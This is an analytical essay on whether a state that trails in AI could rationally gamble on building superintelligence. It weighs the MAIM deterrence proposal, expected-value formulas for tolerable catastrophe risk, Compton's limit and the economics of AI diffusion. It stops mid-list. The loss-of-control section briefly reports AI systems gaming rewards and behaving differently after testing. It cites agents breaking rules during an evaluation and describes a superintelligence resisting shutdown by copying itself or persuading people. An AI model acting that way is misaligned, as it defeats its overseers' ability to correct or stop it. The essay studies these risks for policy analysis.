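# Falling behind in AI as a motive to gamble on superintelligence

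## The question and the proposal that raises it

A country that is losing ground in artificial intelligence (AI) can keep competing and accept that it may end up poorer and weaker than its rivals. Or its government can try to overtake them by building superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one knows how to guarantee that its makers could control it, so the attempt might restore the country's position, achieve nothing, or cause a disaster that harms every country. A *superintelligence bid* is a state's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence before its rivals do, while accepting a serious risk of that disaster. Could a state that is falling behind have good reason to make one?

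The answer matters a great deal to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), which proposes that rival powers deter one another from bidding for superintelligence and compete instead by using AI in their economies and armed forces. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their arrangement works only if the states that do badly in the competition keep to it as well as those that do well.

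### Superintelligence and its dangers

Researchers usually place superintelligence one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly in recent years. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

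The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because AI research is itself a cognitive task. A system that can do a good researcher's work can help design a better system, which then does the next round of research faster. This cycle is called *intelligence recursion* once it is fully autonomous, with AI systems designing their successors without people. Current practice falls short of that, although Rendall and colleagues see an early stage of it in the coding agents on which AI engineering now depends. Skeptics reply that even a brilliant idea would take time to affect an economy, because it has to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice.

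A fast enough recursion might turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, which would let a single state impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their critical infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. Those weapons would not deter a state with a "strategic monopoly", perhaps because AI had located every missile submarine and mobile launcher. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that such methods could be thwarted by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a state would gain less from a successful bid for superintelligence than advocates suppose, and letting a rival get there first would also be less dangerous.

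*Loss of control* is an outcome in which developers can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and every state is harmed. The system need not be hostile. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behavior that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Training also shapes what a system does without revealing why, so a system may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have a strong incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because being shut down would thwart almost any goal. It could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people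 to leave it on.

How likely any of this is remains controversial. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Whatever the true figure, the power that would make superintelligence worth having against a rival's armed forces would also threaten the state that owned it if control failed.

### AI diffusion and the frontier

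*AI diffusion* is the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy and its armed forces. Inventing better AI is a separate activity, and it happens at the *frontier*, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence and the research and computing power that produce them. The American research organization RAND, in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), contrasts a sprint toward AGI with an "AI diffusion marathon" and urges Washington to prepare for the marathon. (Some writers also use "diffusion" for the export of one country's AI systems to others, which is a different matter.)

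Diffusion is hard to measure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, based on the company's own usage data adjusted for factors such as internet access. This share is only a rough guide to national strength because it doesn't measure military use or how far firms have reorganized their work around AI.

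### What the proposal asks of states

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a world with no central authority, in which states rely on their own strength for security. A rival's bid for superintelligence threatens these states whatever the outcome. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of what it builds, and everyone else shares in the catastrophe if it loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

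They model deterrence on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age and call it *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). States threaten to sabotage any rival's bid, through actions ranging from covert cyberattacks on model training to physical strikes on data centers. The authors believe that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. Others dispute whether the threats would work, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into separate claims to test it.

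Nonproliferation means keeping AI systems that can help design a bioweapon or attack a power grid away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which is a common interest of the great powers. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, guard model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained system) against theft, and give companies incentives to build in safeguards against misuse.

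The competitiveness part of the proposal leaves room for rivalry. A state may adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command. It may manufacture advanced chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan cannot cut off its supply, and make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate. The proposal also includes legal rules for AI agents and measures to keep politics stable while automation disrupts employment. Rivals would thus compete in ordinary domains, where one side's success need not endanger the others' survival.

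### The difficulty with losers

Competition in ordinary domains still produces losers, and on the proposal's own account of AI, losing could seriously weaken a state. Hendrycks and colleagues expect successful adoption to be a determining factor in national strength. They also expect AI agents to rival skilled workforces, so that a nation's power comes to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A state that is short of chips or slow to adopt AI could then fall behind its rivals while keeping to the terms of the arrangement. A losing state therefore has more reason to look for some other way out when the case for competing hard is stronger.

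Hendrycks and colleagues also recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar reasoning in an AI race could push officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They compare several powers acting this way to a global game of Russian roulette. If each power's bid carried an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be 19 percent for two bids and about 41 percent for five.

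The passage is weak evidence because it offers a historical analogy but no case of a government that has reasoned this way about AI. The analogy is also loose. The slogan presents a choice between death and defeat, whereas a government considering a bid would choose between defeat and a gamble that could end in death or victory, and the defeat may be much milder than conquest. A government could reject the slogan and still find a bid attractive if the risk were small enough and the decline it faced were bad enough. Still, the authors mean the passage as a warning about racing, and it applies equally well to a state that has lost the kind of competition they recommend.

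The difficulty arises even if a race to superintelligence is not already under way. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race, despite talk of a race in the United States. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues worry that such talk could make China feel compelled to race.

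This motive presupposes that superintelligence is within reach, or that a government believes it is. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) sort the possible futures into eight worlds by asking whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off for an extended period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. In the four worlds where progress levels off, they see more reason to concentrate on adoption than to pour unlimited resources into moonshots. A superintelligence bid in one of those worlds would mostly waste money, but a government has to choose before it knows which world it is in.

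### Three ways of being behind

A *trailing state* is behind in the competition, and a *leading state* is ahead. A country can trail in diffusion, at the frontier, or both.

The United States leads the world in AI innovation but is behind in diffusion. It ranks 21st in adoption, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, with a little more than 30 percent of working-age people using AI. In March 2026 the share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 47.8 percent in France. These figures show that excellent laboratories do not by themselves lead to wide use, but they do not prove that the United States is losing anything economically or militarily. A state in this position has the means to make a bid for superintelligence but a poor excuse for one, since it can improve its standing by using what it has already invented.

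Other countries adopt AI well while they are behind at the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, with figures from 2025, lists the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland as leaders in adoption and notes that they got there without frontier-level model development. A country like this can benefit from other people's inventions, but it depends on foreign suppliers to keep selling it chips and access to models. If they cut it off or kept their best systems for themselves, its position could go from comfortable to bad through no failure of its own.

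A state that is behind in both developing and adopting AI lacks the best systems and doesn't widely use the ones it can get. Its rivals grow richer and militarily stronger relative to it, and it has no area of strength from which to recover. Slow defeat looks most likely for such a state, and a gamble on superintelligence looks most tempting, but the state often lacks what the gamble requires.

### Who could make a bid at all

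Training a frontier model takes data centers, electricity, skilled people, and enormous numbers of specialized chips. Sullivan and Feldman point out that control over the hardware and energy determines who can train the leading systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the strategic importance of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear era.

Very few states have much AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.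 Even China is far behind on some measures. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

A government also doesn't necessarily control the chips within its borders. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US government neither owns the country's leading laboratories nor decides what they build, so it would have to work through private firms or take them over to make a bid for superintelligence.

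Talent can make up for some missing hardware. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to pruning, deduplication and curation. This is a reason to count a state's researchers as well as its processors. But it is weak evidence that a small team could reach superintelligence first, since matching an existing model on some tests is easier than surpassing all existing models.

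Many more countries have AGI research programs than have leading models. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 such programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Yet in Microsoft's 2025 figures, only seven countries had a model among the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. The group of possible gamblers may grow, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. For now, the problem concerns the few states that are weak enough to want the gamble but strong enough to attempt it.

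### What an assessor has to work out

A bid is rational, as the term is used here, if it would serve the state's own survival, security and prosperity better than holding back would. A rational bid could still be a calamity for everyone else. To judge whether a bid is rational, an assessor has to answer the following questions in order, because the later answers build on the earlier ones.

1. What outcomes is the state choosing between, and how should it combine their probabilities and values into a single comparison?
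2. What can the state expect if it makes no bid? This is its *fallback*.
3. If it bids from behind, how likely is it to win?
4. Does waiting make its prospects worse, so that it has a *window*, a period in which it can act on better terms than it will have later?
5. How does a rival's threat of sabotage alter the comparison?
6. Did states that were losing earlier contests gamble as this reasoning predicts?
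7. Do people who are behind take risks that the calculation would not justify?
8. What do the answers imply for China, the United States and Russia, and under what conditions would falling behind justify a bid?

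## Writing the choice down as a comparison of expected values

A government that makes no superintelligence bid gets its fallback. If it bids, it may win safely, win and then lose control of what it has built, or fail to build superintelligence first. To compare the two options, an assessor gives each outcome a number for how good it would be for the state, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. The total is the option's *expected value*.

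Cold War strategists treated nuclear war in much the same way. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, presented *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* to a meeting of economists in December 1960. In his model, a superpower either strikes or waits, and the analyst calculates how likely an enemy strike must be for striking first to look as good as waiting. A calculation like this shows which of a government's beliefs the decision depends on, though it can't settle the decision itself.

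### Putting numbers on the outcomes

Only the relative distances between outcomes matter, so an assessor can freely choose the values of two outcomes, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Here, a safe win is worth 1. Total and lasting defeat, in which a rival dictates terms but the country and its people survive, is worth 0.

The fallback is worth L. A failed bid is worth F, which is usually less than L because the state has used money, chips and talent that could have gone to AI diffusion. A threat of sabotage could lower F further. Loss of control is worth −C. If C is 2, the drop from total defeat to loss of control is twice the drop from a safe win to total defeat.

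The state has probability p of reaching superintelligence before its rivals and, if it does, probability r of losing control.

| Outcome | Chance if the state bids | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe win | p(1 − r) | 1 |
| Loss of control | p × r | −C |
| Failed bid | 1 − p | F |

The chance that a bid ends in disaster is p × r, which can be much smaller than r. A state with a 30 percent chance of success and a 20 percent risk of losing control if it succeeds has a 6 percent risk of disaster overall.

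This comparison leaves out several possibilities, including that a reckless program might do great damage without winning and that winning might be a matter of degree. If Fearon is right that countermeasures would reduce a superintelligence's advantages, a safe win is worth less. Because L, F and C are measured relative to the value of a safe win, all three would be larger, and the bid would look worse.

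### The highest risk worth taking

Multiplying each value in the table by its chance and adding the results gives the expected value of a bid:

p(1 − r) − p × r × C + (1 − p)F = p[1 − r(1 + C)] + (1 − p)F

The risk r carries a weight of 1 + C, rather than just C, because a state that loses control suffers the catastrophe and also forfeits the win. The state does better to gamble if

p[1 − r(1 + C)] + (1 − p)F > L

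To find the highest risk that the state should tolerate, subtract (1 − p)F from both sides, divide by p, and solve for r. The bid is worth making only if r is below

r* = [1 − (L − (1 − p)F)/p] / (1 + C)

The same formula is easier to interpret in a different arrangement:

r* = [(1 − F) − (L − F)/p] / (1 + C)

Here 1 − F is how much more success is worth than failure, and L − F is what a state gives up by trying. Dividing L − F by p gives the average amount given up per success. A state with a one-in-three chance of winning would, on average, give up L − F three times for each win.

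If a failed bid would leave a state much worse off than not trying, and its odds of winning are poor, r* is negative and the bid is a mistake even with perfect safety. But if a state is so badly off that failure could not make things worse, L and F are equal and p drops out of the formula. Such a state only has to decide whether winning would be worth the danger, however unlikely it is to win.

### An illustrative example

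Suppose two hypothetical states each have a 30 percent chance of success. One is in mild decline, with a fallback worth 0.3 and a failed bid worth 0.2. The other is in steep decline, with a fallback worth 0.1 and a failed bid worth 0.05. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

For the state in mild decline, (1 − p)F is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. Subtracting that from the fallback leaves 0.16, and dividing by 0.3 gives about 0.53. The numerator of r* is therefore about 0.47. If C is 2, the denominator is 3, and the state can tolerate a risk of about 16 percent.

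| State | L | F | Tolerable risk if C = 2 | Tolerable risk if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild decline | 0.3 | 0.2 | 16% | 4% |
| Steep decline | 0.1 | 0.05 | 26% | 7% |

Decline makes a state more willing to gamble. Going from mild to steep decline raises the tolerable risk by about two-thirds, whatever the value of C. But raising C from 2 to 10 cuts the tolerable risk by almost three-quarters, so a steeply declining state whose leaders set C at 10 should accept less than half the risk that a mildly declining state should accept with C at 2.

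Decline has a limited effect because a state can't fall further than total defeat. Even if L and F are both 0, the tolerable risk is only 1/(1 + C), or 33 percent when C is 2 and 9 percent when C is 10. C has no such limit, but it matters more than decline only if leaders disagree widely about it. If every government put C between 2 and 3, the difference between mild and steep decline would matter more.

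Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In this example, the state in mild decline would accept an r of 10 percent only if its C were below about 3.7, and the state in steep decline only if its C were below about 6.8. Those values are low for an outcome that could include human extinction, but a government that thinks mainly about its own survival as a great power might set C that low. A double-digit risk for the bid as a whole is harder to justify, because with a 30 percent chance of success, p × r reaches 10 percent only if r is at least 33 percent. With r at 33 percent and C at 2, even a state with nothing left to lose would only break even.

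### Compton's limit

A state that took "Better dead than Red" literally would prefer death to defeat, so its C would be negative. Even if catastrophe and total defeat were equally bad (C = 0), the two states in the example would tolerate risks of 47 and 78 percent.

The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project. Some of his colleagues feared that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk that. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Robert Oppenheimer asked Compton what risk was acceptable, and that Compton set the limit at three in a million. They want governments to stay near that figure when deciding whether to start an intelligence recursion.

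Compton's limit applies to the risk that the explosion itself would destroy the world, so it corresponds to r. The two states in the example would adopt this limit only if C were about 156,000 under mild decline and 261,000 under steep decline. With C at 2, both states tolerate more than 50,000 times as much risk as Compton allowed.

The evidence for the number is shaky. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) quotes at length. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of her quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The science journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports Buck's figure differently, as one in three million. Hans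 Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, told Horgan that he had found the reaction incredibly unlikely as early as 1942 and that Compton never saw his calculations. In a published letter that Yiu quotes, Bethe insisted that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities".

Compton's limit is therefore a useful benchmark, but it is poor evidence of how officials behave when they fear an enemy. Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and according to Nautilus they decided they had to press ahead while their colleagues estimated the risk. The calculations were soon reassuring enough that nobody had to choose between letting Germany win and running a serious risk of ending the world. A government considering a bid for superintelligence may have to make that kind of choice.

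### Leaders who refuse to trade extinction against defeat

Comparing expected values assumes that C is finite, so that a good enough prize could always make up for a small enough risk of catastrophe. Some leaders may reject that assumption because they regard extinction as incomparably worse than any defeat. For them, C is in effect infinite and r* is zero, so the state's decline makes no difference to its decision.

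Taken strictly, this position would forbid almost everything. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He puts that chance above one in 10^30, and people cross streets anyway. A leader who treats extinction as categorically worse than any other outcome therefore still needs to set the limit on acceptable risk above zero.

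Häggström uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says that his own might be as high as 2 percent, in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. When pressed, he also put the chance that the AI race will play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent. In the terms used here, a Faust parameter is a cap on r*, while an estimate of the danger bears on r.

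A cap greatly weakens the link between decline and gambling. If the leaders of both states in the example refused any r above 2 percent, the most either state would tolerate is 2 percent, rather than the 16 and 26 percent the formula gives when C is 2, and this would stay the same if they fell further behind.

But a cap is easy to misapply. Häggström warns that someone who accepts a 2 percent risk from one AI model will presumably accept it again from the next, and that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The same problem arises within a single bid that involves an intelligence recursion. If each of ten successive generations of AI carried an independent 2 percent risk, the total would be about 18 percent. A leader with a 2 percent cap therefore has to apply it to the whole bid rather than to each generation.

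Loss of control also needn't mean extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes possible outcomes that range from harm short of catastrophe to the end of humanity, and notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. For a leader who uses expected value, C is the average damage over these outcomes. If half of all losses of control were worth −0.5 and the other half −10, C would be 5.25. A leader who caps the risk of extinction has to separate extinction from the other outcomes. If one loss of control in four led to extinction, a 2 percent cap would permit an 8 percent risk of losing control.

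Häggström doubts expected value for another reason. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to trust the product of a tiny probability and an enormous loss. That doubt has little force against the risks in the example, since 16 percent is not tiny. A government with 100 million citizens that counted only their lives would record 100 of the 8,000 expected deaths in his calculation, so a low C may reflect indifference to foreigners as much as ambition.

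### A rival that may cause the catastrophe anyway

So far, the state has avoided catastrophe by holding back. But a rival might make its own bid and lose control. Suppose the chance of this is s unless the state wins first and stops the rival's attempt. Holding back is then worth (1 − s)L − sC, and a failed bid is worth (1 − s)F − sC. The highest tolerable risk becomes

r* = [1 + sC − (1 − s)(L − (1 − p)F)/p] / (1 + C)

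If s is 10 percent, the risk that the state in mild decline will tolerate rises from 16 to 24 percent when C is 2, and from 4 to 14 percent when C is 10. For the state in steep decline, it rises from 26 to just over 33 percent when C is 2, and from 7 to 16 percent when C is 10. The state's bid adds less danger because some of the danger exists already. At an r of 24 percent, the bid by the mildly declining state raises the total chance of disaster from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Without a dangerous rival, the same bid would raise it from zero to about 7 percent.

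The change is greatest for the most cautious leaders. As C grows without limit, r* now approaches s instead of falling to zero. A leader who cares only about preventing extinction would therefore bid whenever r was below 10 percent. This is the best argument for racing that a safety-minded government could make.

The safety argument for racing rests on two assumptions that a trailing state should find hard to accept: that winning would let it stop the rival, and that its bid would not make the rival more dangerous in the meantime. Two-player game models examine how each side's choice affects the other's, but arithmetic is enough to show the problem. If the state's chance of winning, p, is 30 percent, it fails 70 percent of the time and leaves the rival's bid in place. Suppose the rival responded by cutting corners, and the chance that its bid ends in catastrophe, s, rose from 10 percent to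 anything above about 14.3 percent. The state's bid would then increase the total chance of catastrophe even if its own system were perfectly safe. Because a trailing state is the one most likely to fail, it has the weakest claim to be racing for safety's sake.

### Not knowing how large the risk is

Nobody can measure r in advance, and informed people disagree widely about it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that lasting control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. On his argument, guaranteeing control would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, even though the system would be modifying itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that whoever builds superintelligence first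 "will lose and take the rest of the world with them". According to PC Gamer, he has put the likelihood that highly advanced AI will threaten humanity at 90 percent, and he wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control of a full-speed recursion is highly likely with existing safeguards.

If r were 90 percent, a state should bid only if its leaders thought catastrophe barely worse than total defeat. But a government will probably give some weight to several views. Because the expected value of a bid falls linearly as r rises, only the average estimate matters. Suppose an official gives one-fifth of her confidence to 90 percent and the rest to 2 percent, roughly Aaronson's figure (though his concerns extinction, a narrower event). Her average is just under 20 percent. With C at 2, that is too high to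 justify a bid by the state in mild decline but low enough for the state in steep decline. With C at 10, it is too high for both. So a small chance that the pessimists are right can determine whether a bid is worthwhile, even for someone who thinks they are probably wrong.

Hellman, writing about the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, argues that estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can still help settle a dispute. In the example, an r of 0.1 percent would justify a bid by either state at either value of C, and an r of 50 percent would justify none. An estimate near 10 percent is much less useful, because an error of a factor of two or three could reverse the answer.

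Governments are also likely to underestimate r. Ord notes that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations about igniting the atmosphere, and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because it would greatly benefit their country. He doubts that anyone should have trusted them fully. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. If a team calculates r at three in a million but has a 1 percent chance of having made a serious mistake that puts the true risk at 1 percent, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, more than thirty times Compton's limit. Ord suggests asking a red team to argue against going ahead and a separate group of scientists to repeat the analysis, but a state that feels it is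 falling behind would have to accept the delay.

Disagreement among governments makes a gamble more likely. Ord describes the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of several parties can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic party decides for everyone, so the step happens too often. If five states should all hold back, but each has an independent 20 percent chance of underestimating r badly enough to bid, the chance that at least one bids is 67 percent. Ord cites a proposed remedy in which the parties pool their estimates and act on the median, or simply vote. Three physicists voted in March 1939, when Enrico Fermi wanted to publish work on the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction and Leo Szilard and Edward Teller did not. Fermi agreed to abide by the majority. Under this remedy, a trailing state would have to let its rivals' estimates overrule its own, even though those rivals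 gain if it holds back.

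## Estimating what the state gets if it does not gamble

A state that does not bid for superintelligence still has an economy, armed forces and time to improve both. The fallback, L, is the value of that future on the scale where total defeat is 0 and a safe win is 1. Estimating L requires judging how much the state is likely to lose, whether it could recover, and what its rivals could do to it in the meantime. A large loss that the state can recover from within a decade or two gives it much less reason to gamble than a smaller but permanent one.

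### Diffusion takes decades

Economists call a technology *general-purpose* if it keeps improving, spreads through most of the economy, and needs many other inventions before it pays off. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples, and many economists put AI in the same class.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory of national power on this idea in his thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*. He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest, wherever it was invented. On this view, ordinary engineers and common technical standards matter more than a handful of brilliant laboratories. The standard account holds instead that a rising power overtakes an established one by dominating innovation in a few new industries and collecting monopoly profits from them.

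One of his cases is the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States replaced Britain as the leading industrial economy. Germany dominated the new chemical industry, so by the standard account it should have taken the lead. The United States was strong in machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts for everything from sewing machines to farm equipment. Europe had better science, but the United States trained more people to use the machines and adopted them in more industries.

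Even in the United States, the country that used electricity best, factories saw the largest productivity gains only in the 1920s, about four decades after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Ding and Allan Dafoe explain in *Engines of Power* (2021) that the main benefits arrived after factories rebuilt their power systems so that each machine ran on its own electric motor. If AI follows the same course, its effective diffusion will take decades and require many complementary innovations, according to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020). The economist Lee, in *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* (2026), thinks the early evidence points that way.

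A diffusion gap is therefore a weak reason to gamble. It opens slowly, and the government controls most of the remedies, such as training, procurement and standards. A state that is behind today may also end up ahead, as the United States did.

But slow change can also make a gap last. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and, after two centuries of diffusion, is about a twenty-fifth today. A state able to attempt a superintelligence bid has universities, engineers and capital, so it resembles the United States of 1870 more than it resembles Mali. Still, there have been few industrial revolutions, and AI may not follow their pattern.

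### Growth that might compound

The White House raised that possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The paper is about whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, the first being the period when industrializing nations pulled away from the rest of the world.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes some people's view that an intelligence recursion would let the country with the best AI improve fastest, so even a small head start would become insurmountable.

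An essay from a research nonprofit, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labor, which produces more output, so its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. The essay illustrates this with the equation

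Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets the pace. Suppose a rival starts at half the leader's size. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the rival's has grown by a factor of only 1.8, and the leader is eleven times as large.

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single large economy, so a leader could outgrow all the others only if it started with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a leader could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and the leader in AI might see a similar rise.

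Copying is a bigger obstacle. The leader has to discover each new technology, while other countries can imitate it, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology, because they would have abundant AI labor to sell and most of the factories and workers that could use it are abroad. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, at some cost to its own income.

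A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to stop without much effort from the leader. Leaks and spying depend on people who know secrets, and if AI systems did all the research inside a data center, no human would know anything worth leaking. Hacking a more advanced rival would also be very hard. A head start of a few years, or possibly months, might then be enough for even a small country to outgrow the rest of the world. This assumes that the intelligence recursion runs for a long time. If it leveled off while the leader was still building robots and factories, other countries would have years to obtain comparable AI and build their own factories.

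A lead could also last without any recursion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is easier to put to use, and using it generates experience that makes it better. In one illustrative case, the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by about 20 percent a year on their own, halving every three and a half years. But each gap also widens the other, with a strength of 0.9. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if the product of these two strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of decay. Here the products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows.

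Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different settings. The economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires a difference in annual growth of about 26 percentage points.

These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody has data on the strength of the two feedbacks, so he let each take any value from 0 to 1. When both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, about six times the 0.04 in the example above, so his choice of ranges is a major reason divergence is common in his results. He also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it.

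Two of his other results are more useful to a trailing state. Lengthening the leader's head start from 3 months to 24 hardly changed how often the economies converged, so the size of today's gap is a poor guide to whether it will last. A follower that responded while the gap was small did much better than one that waited, except when an intelligence recursion was driving the divergence. What the state gets if it does not gamble therefore depends partly on what it does early on.

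A government that can't tell which account is right can average them, as it would with estimates of r. Suppose its fallback is worth 0.4 if diffusion is slow and 0.1 if growth compounds, and that a failed bid would leave it 0.1 worse off in either case. L is 0.31 if it thinks compounding growth has a 30 percent chance, and 0.19 if it thinks the chance is 70 percent. With the same 30 percent chance of winning as before and C at 2, moving from the first estimate to the second raises the highest risk it should tolerate from about 15 to 19 percent, so a large change in its view of economic growth makes only a modest difference to the decision.

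### How far nuclear weapons limit the loss

James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a country can be much poorer than its rivals without being at their mercy. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so its safety from invasion no longer depends on its relative size. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 percent of China's, and the American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's. Its nuclear weapons still make it very dangerous to invade, so even an enormous gap in wealth doesn't by itself defeat a deterrent.

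Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than a foreign power cares about overthrowing it.

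To end the protection that nuclear weapons give a state, AI would have to provide a reliable way to destroy its nuclear forces or stop its missiles. People who expect the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe think AI might do either. It could reveal the location of every submarine, guide interceptors to incoming missiles, or break into the systems leaders use to order a launch.

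Fearon has a reply to each of these possibilities:

- **Finding submarines and launchers.** The attacker must destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at nearly the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can add decoys, or keep its submarines in a lake that enemy forces cannot reach, such as Lake Baikal.
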